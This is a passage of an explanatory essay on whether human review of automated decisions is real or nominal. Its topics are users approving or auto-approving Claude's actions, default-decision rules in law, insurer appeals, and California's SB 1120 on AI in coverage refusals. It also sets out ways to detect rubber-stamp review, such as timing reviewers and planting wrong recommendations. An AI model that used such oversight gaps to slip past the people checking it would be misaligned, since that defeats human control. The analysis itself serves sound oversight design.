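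The same users can be demanding when a decision affects the whole task. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. But people may reject a safe plan because they want something different, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't only reflect how carefully they review.

Many users turn off approval requests. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. These users may have learned from experience that the tool is reliable. People who dislike supervising software may also be more likely to keep using it.

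Anthropic says that automatic mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and that teams using it complete about 25% more pull requests. But Anthropic benefits when its product runs longer without interruption, and teams that choose automatic mode may have been faster already. Still, if people catch one dangerous command in seven, replacing their approval with a software check removes less protection than it seems to. The user also bears much of the damage if she approves something harmful, so she has less reason than an insurer to choose a default at other people's expense.

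### When a deadline decides the case

Some laws set in advance what happens when an office doesn't decide in time. Under a "deemed approved" rule, an application succeeds if the office hasn't decided it by a deadline. California has had such a rule for many building permits since the 1970s, and some US states apply one to requests for prior authorization. Similarly, companies planning a large merger in the United States can usually complete it once a waiting period has passed without an objection. In France, two months of official silence used to mean refusal for most requests. Since 2014 it has generally meant acceptance, with a long list of exceptions that includes most requests for money.

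A deemed-approved rule gives an office that wants to keep the power to refuse a reason to decide on time, but it can also lead to hurried refusals. Suppose that 66 applications an hour reach the ten-reviewer desk, which can properly review 60, and that an official can return an application as incomplete in two minutes. If the office does nothing, six applications an hour are approved by default. To prevent that, it must return seven or eight an hour unread, because the returns also take time. Applicants who face many requests for more documents are no better off than if they had waited.

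Officials can also delay the deadline. California's permit deadline generally starts only once an application is complete, so an agency can gain time by finding something missing. Merger authorities extend the waiting period by asking for more information.

Drug approvals offer some evidence that deadlines affect the quality of review. The US drug regulator, the FDA, has been under strong pressure to decide by its review deadlines, although it doesn't automatically approve a drug when one passes. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data, and the pattern may instead arise because drugs that are harder to review take until the deadline.

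A "deemed denied" rule can protect people from endless delay by letting them go to court. Anyone with an injury claim against the US government has to take it to the responsible agency first. If the agency hasn't decided within six months, the claimant can treat the delay as a denial and sue, or keep waiting if talks are going well. The 2026 immigration rule also turns inaction into a denial, but it gives the person no choice, and the next court is much harder to reach without a lawyer.

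Under deemed denial, an agency that expects to defend its silence in court has a reason to decide sooner. If few people sue, the agency can clear cases by waiting, without any disadvantage to itself.

According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the median decision on a standard prior authorization request in 2025 took about one day, although insurers had 14 or 15. A rule that applied only after two weeks would not have affected the typical request, but it could still matter a great deal for the slowest ones, whose waiting times the median doesn't show.

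Automatic review of refusals may have a stronger effect. If a private Medicare insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, a step that other insurance programmes don't have. Medicare insurers overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal website. KFF cites a federal inspector's suggestion that insurers may examine an appeal more carefully when they know an outsider will see it next.

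The comparison is imperfect because the programmes cover different patients and treatments. Centene, which sells all three kinds of plan, overturned more than 90% of contested refusals in Medicare and 54% in plans sold through the website, which fits the inspector's idea. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid, where no automatic outside review follows. If the idea is right, the rule improves the review people get when they appeal, but does much less for the majority who don't appeal.

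### A doctor for refusals but not for approvals

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates how health insurers use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the relevant field, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI the insurer uses for these reviews must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about other patients. Insurers can still let software approve requests without a doctor.

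This makes refusal more expensive than approval, so an overloaded insurer should lean towards approving. How strongly depends on what the doctor has to do. At $150 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs five cents, so if a signature is enough, the insurer still has almost as much reason to refuse a claim when refusal saves $135. But if a proper refusal costs a few hundred dollars, as it did at Cigna before PxDx, the insurer will pay the claim.

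California already had a rule that only qualified professionals could refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on it. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, so the dispute is about whether their signatures amounted to a medical decision. The same dispute could arise under SB 1120. The law's stronger protection may be the duty to consider each patient's circumstances, which doctors can't do from a diagnosis code and a procedure code alone.

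It is too early to see whether refusals have fallen, because KFF's latest figures for California's own insurance marketplace are for 2023. Insurers there refused 21% of claims from in-network providers that year. The law also can't apply to everyone, because federal law exempts plans that private employers fund themselves from most state insurance rules. KFF notes that such plans cover most insured Americans under 65.

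### Telling a nominal review from a real one

A very short time per item can rule out careful reading. A doctor who averages 1.2 seconds per item finishes a batch of 50 in one minute, which is long enough to open one file but not all 50. A longer time is weaker evidence of careful reading, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Operators can compare review times with how long a competent person needs to read the same material, which they can measure by timing a few reviewers who have no queue.

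The share of decisions that reviewers change is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. Suppose reviewers overrule the software in 1% of cases and are right each time. They catch half of its mistakes if it is wrong 2% of the time, but only a tenth if it is wrong 10% of the time. To find out how often it is wrong, someone has to re-examine a random sample of the cases reviewers signed, including those that nobody appealed.

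Managers can also cause a low rate directly. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, with a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under such a target, reviewers would rarely change the outcome even if they had a whole afternoon for each patient.

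Comparing quiet weeks with busy ones can separate this from overload. Three made-up desks, all checking decisions that software has drafted, show the difference:

| | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Desk A | 10 minutes a case, 8% changed | 4 minutes a case, 3% changed |
| Desk B | 5 seconds a case, 0.1% changed | 5 seconds a case, 0.1% changed |
| Desk C | 10 minutes a case, 8% changed | 10 minutes a case, 8% changed, and a growing backlog |

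Desk A's reviewers check less because they are overloaded, and more staff would help. At Desk B, more staff would probably sign just as fast, because the operator has designed the review that way or discourages changes. Desk C still reviews properly, but its applicants wait longer. The software company whose developers doubled their output resembles Desk A, since its reviewers approved far more changes without comment as the load grew. Cigna's process, as ProPublica describes it, resembles Desk B.

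The pattern can mislead if busy weeks bring easier cases, or if reviewers work faster because they have better tools. An operator can avoid both problems by planting the same wrong recommendations in quiet and busy weeks. This test is also harder to pass without actually reviewing the case than a minimum reading time is, because the reviewer has to notice the mistake.
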